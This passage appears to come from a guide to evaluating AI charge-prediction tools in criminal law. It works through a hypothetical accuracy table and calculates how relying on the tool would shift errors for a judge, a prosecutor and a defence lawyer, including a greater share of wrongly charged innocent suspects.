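Most charge prediction research would fail the checklist's item on data, because the facts it uses come from judgments. But the checklist has no minimum scores and doesn't cover how people respond to wrong suggestions, and a buyer needs figures for both.

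### A worked decision

Suppose a company advertises 91% accuracy for a tool that returns one of 60 charges or "not established". A careful buyer asks for more information and receives this hypothetical record.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on facts from recent judgments | 91% |
| The same, after removing wording that gives away the charge | 88% |
| Right charge on police files, for suspects who should face a charge | 79% |
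| "Not established" on police files, for the same suspects | 3% |
| Some charge on police files, for suspects who should not face one | 70% |
| Changes seizure to robbery after the buyer adds a knife | 84% |
| Changes seizure to robbery after the buyer adds a baton | 35% |
| Repeats the original charge in judgments that a higher court corrected | 80% |
| Changes its label when only the suspect's occupation changes | 9% |
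| Changes its label when only the wording changes | 4% |
| Prosecutors decide correctly where the tool is right: alone, then with the tool | 90%, 97% |
| Prosecutors decide correctly where the tool is wrong: alone, then with the tool | 80%, 60% |
| Reasons given | None |

Suppose a judge uses the tool to check 1,000 draft judgments, 20 of which name the wrong charge. The tool repeats 80% of such mistakes, so it warns about only four of them. It also disagrees with about 9% of the 980 correct drafts, which adds 88 false alarms. Only four of the 92 warnings are useful, and 16 wrong drafts appear to have passed a check. Because the warnings come without reasons, the judge has to review the whole case each time. The judge should reject the tool and would do better to buy a program that flags a missing finding on intent.

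**The prosecutor.** Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suspects should not face any charge. The tool is right about 711 of the other 900 and about 30 of these 100, so it is right in 741 cases and wrong in 259. Prosecutors working alone decide correctly in

0.90 × 741 + 0.80 × 259 ≈ 874 cases.

With the tool, they decide correctly in

0.97 × 741 + 0.60 × 259 ≈ 874 cases.

The total number of errors is the same with the tool, but they affect different people. Working alone, prosecutors wrongly charge about 17 of the 100 suspects who should go free. With the tool they wrongly charge about 29, because they follow it in many of the 70 cases where it names a charge, but about 12 fewer of the other suspects get the wrong decision. Someone who thinks it worse to prosecute an innocent person than to choose the wrong charge for a guilty one should reject the tool on these figures. The effect of the suspect's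 occupation is another reason for a public authority to refuse it.

The office could reasonably run a further trial in which prosecutors record their own charge, and the evidence for each element, before they see the tool's label. It should adopt the tool only if the share of wrongly charged suspects does not rise.

**The defence lawyer.** The lawyer has the same police file but can use the output differently. Of the 1,000 suspects, the tool returns "not established" for 30 who should go free and 27 who should not. That label is right 53% of the time (30 of 57), while only 10% of all suspects should go free, so it gives the lawyer a good reason to look for the element that the evidence does not support. When the tool names a charge, the chance that the suspect should go free falls only from 10% to 7.4% (70 of 943), so a named charge is not a good reason to give up on a defence.

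The lawyer can also check the label against the file before anyone acts on it, and a mistaken hint mainly wastes the time spent following it up. The tool may therefore be worth buying at a modest price if it keeps the client's information confidential. The lawyer should not quote the 91% to the client, because that figure is based on facts that judges wrote after the trial. The lawyer also should not use the tool to predict how the charge would change if the court accepted a different account of the weapon, since it missed the baton in 65% of cases.
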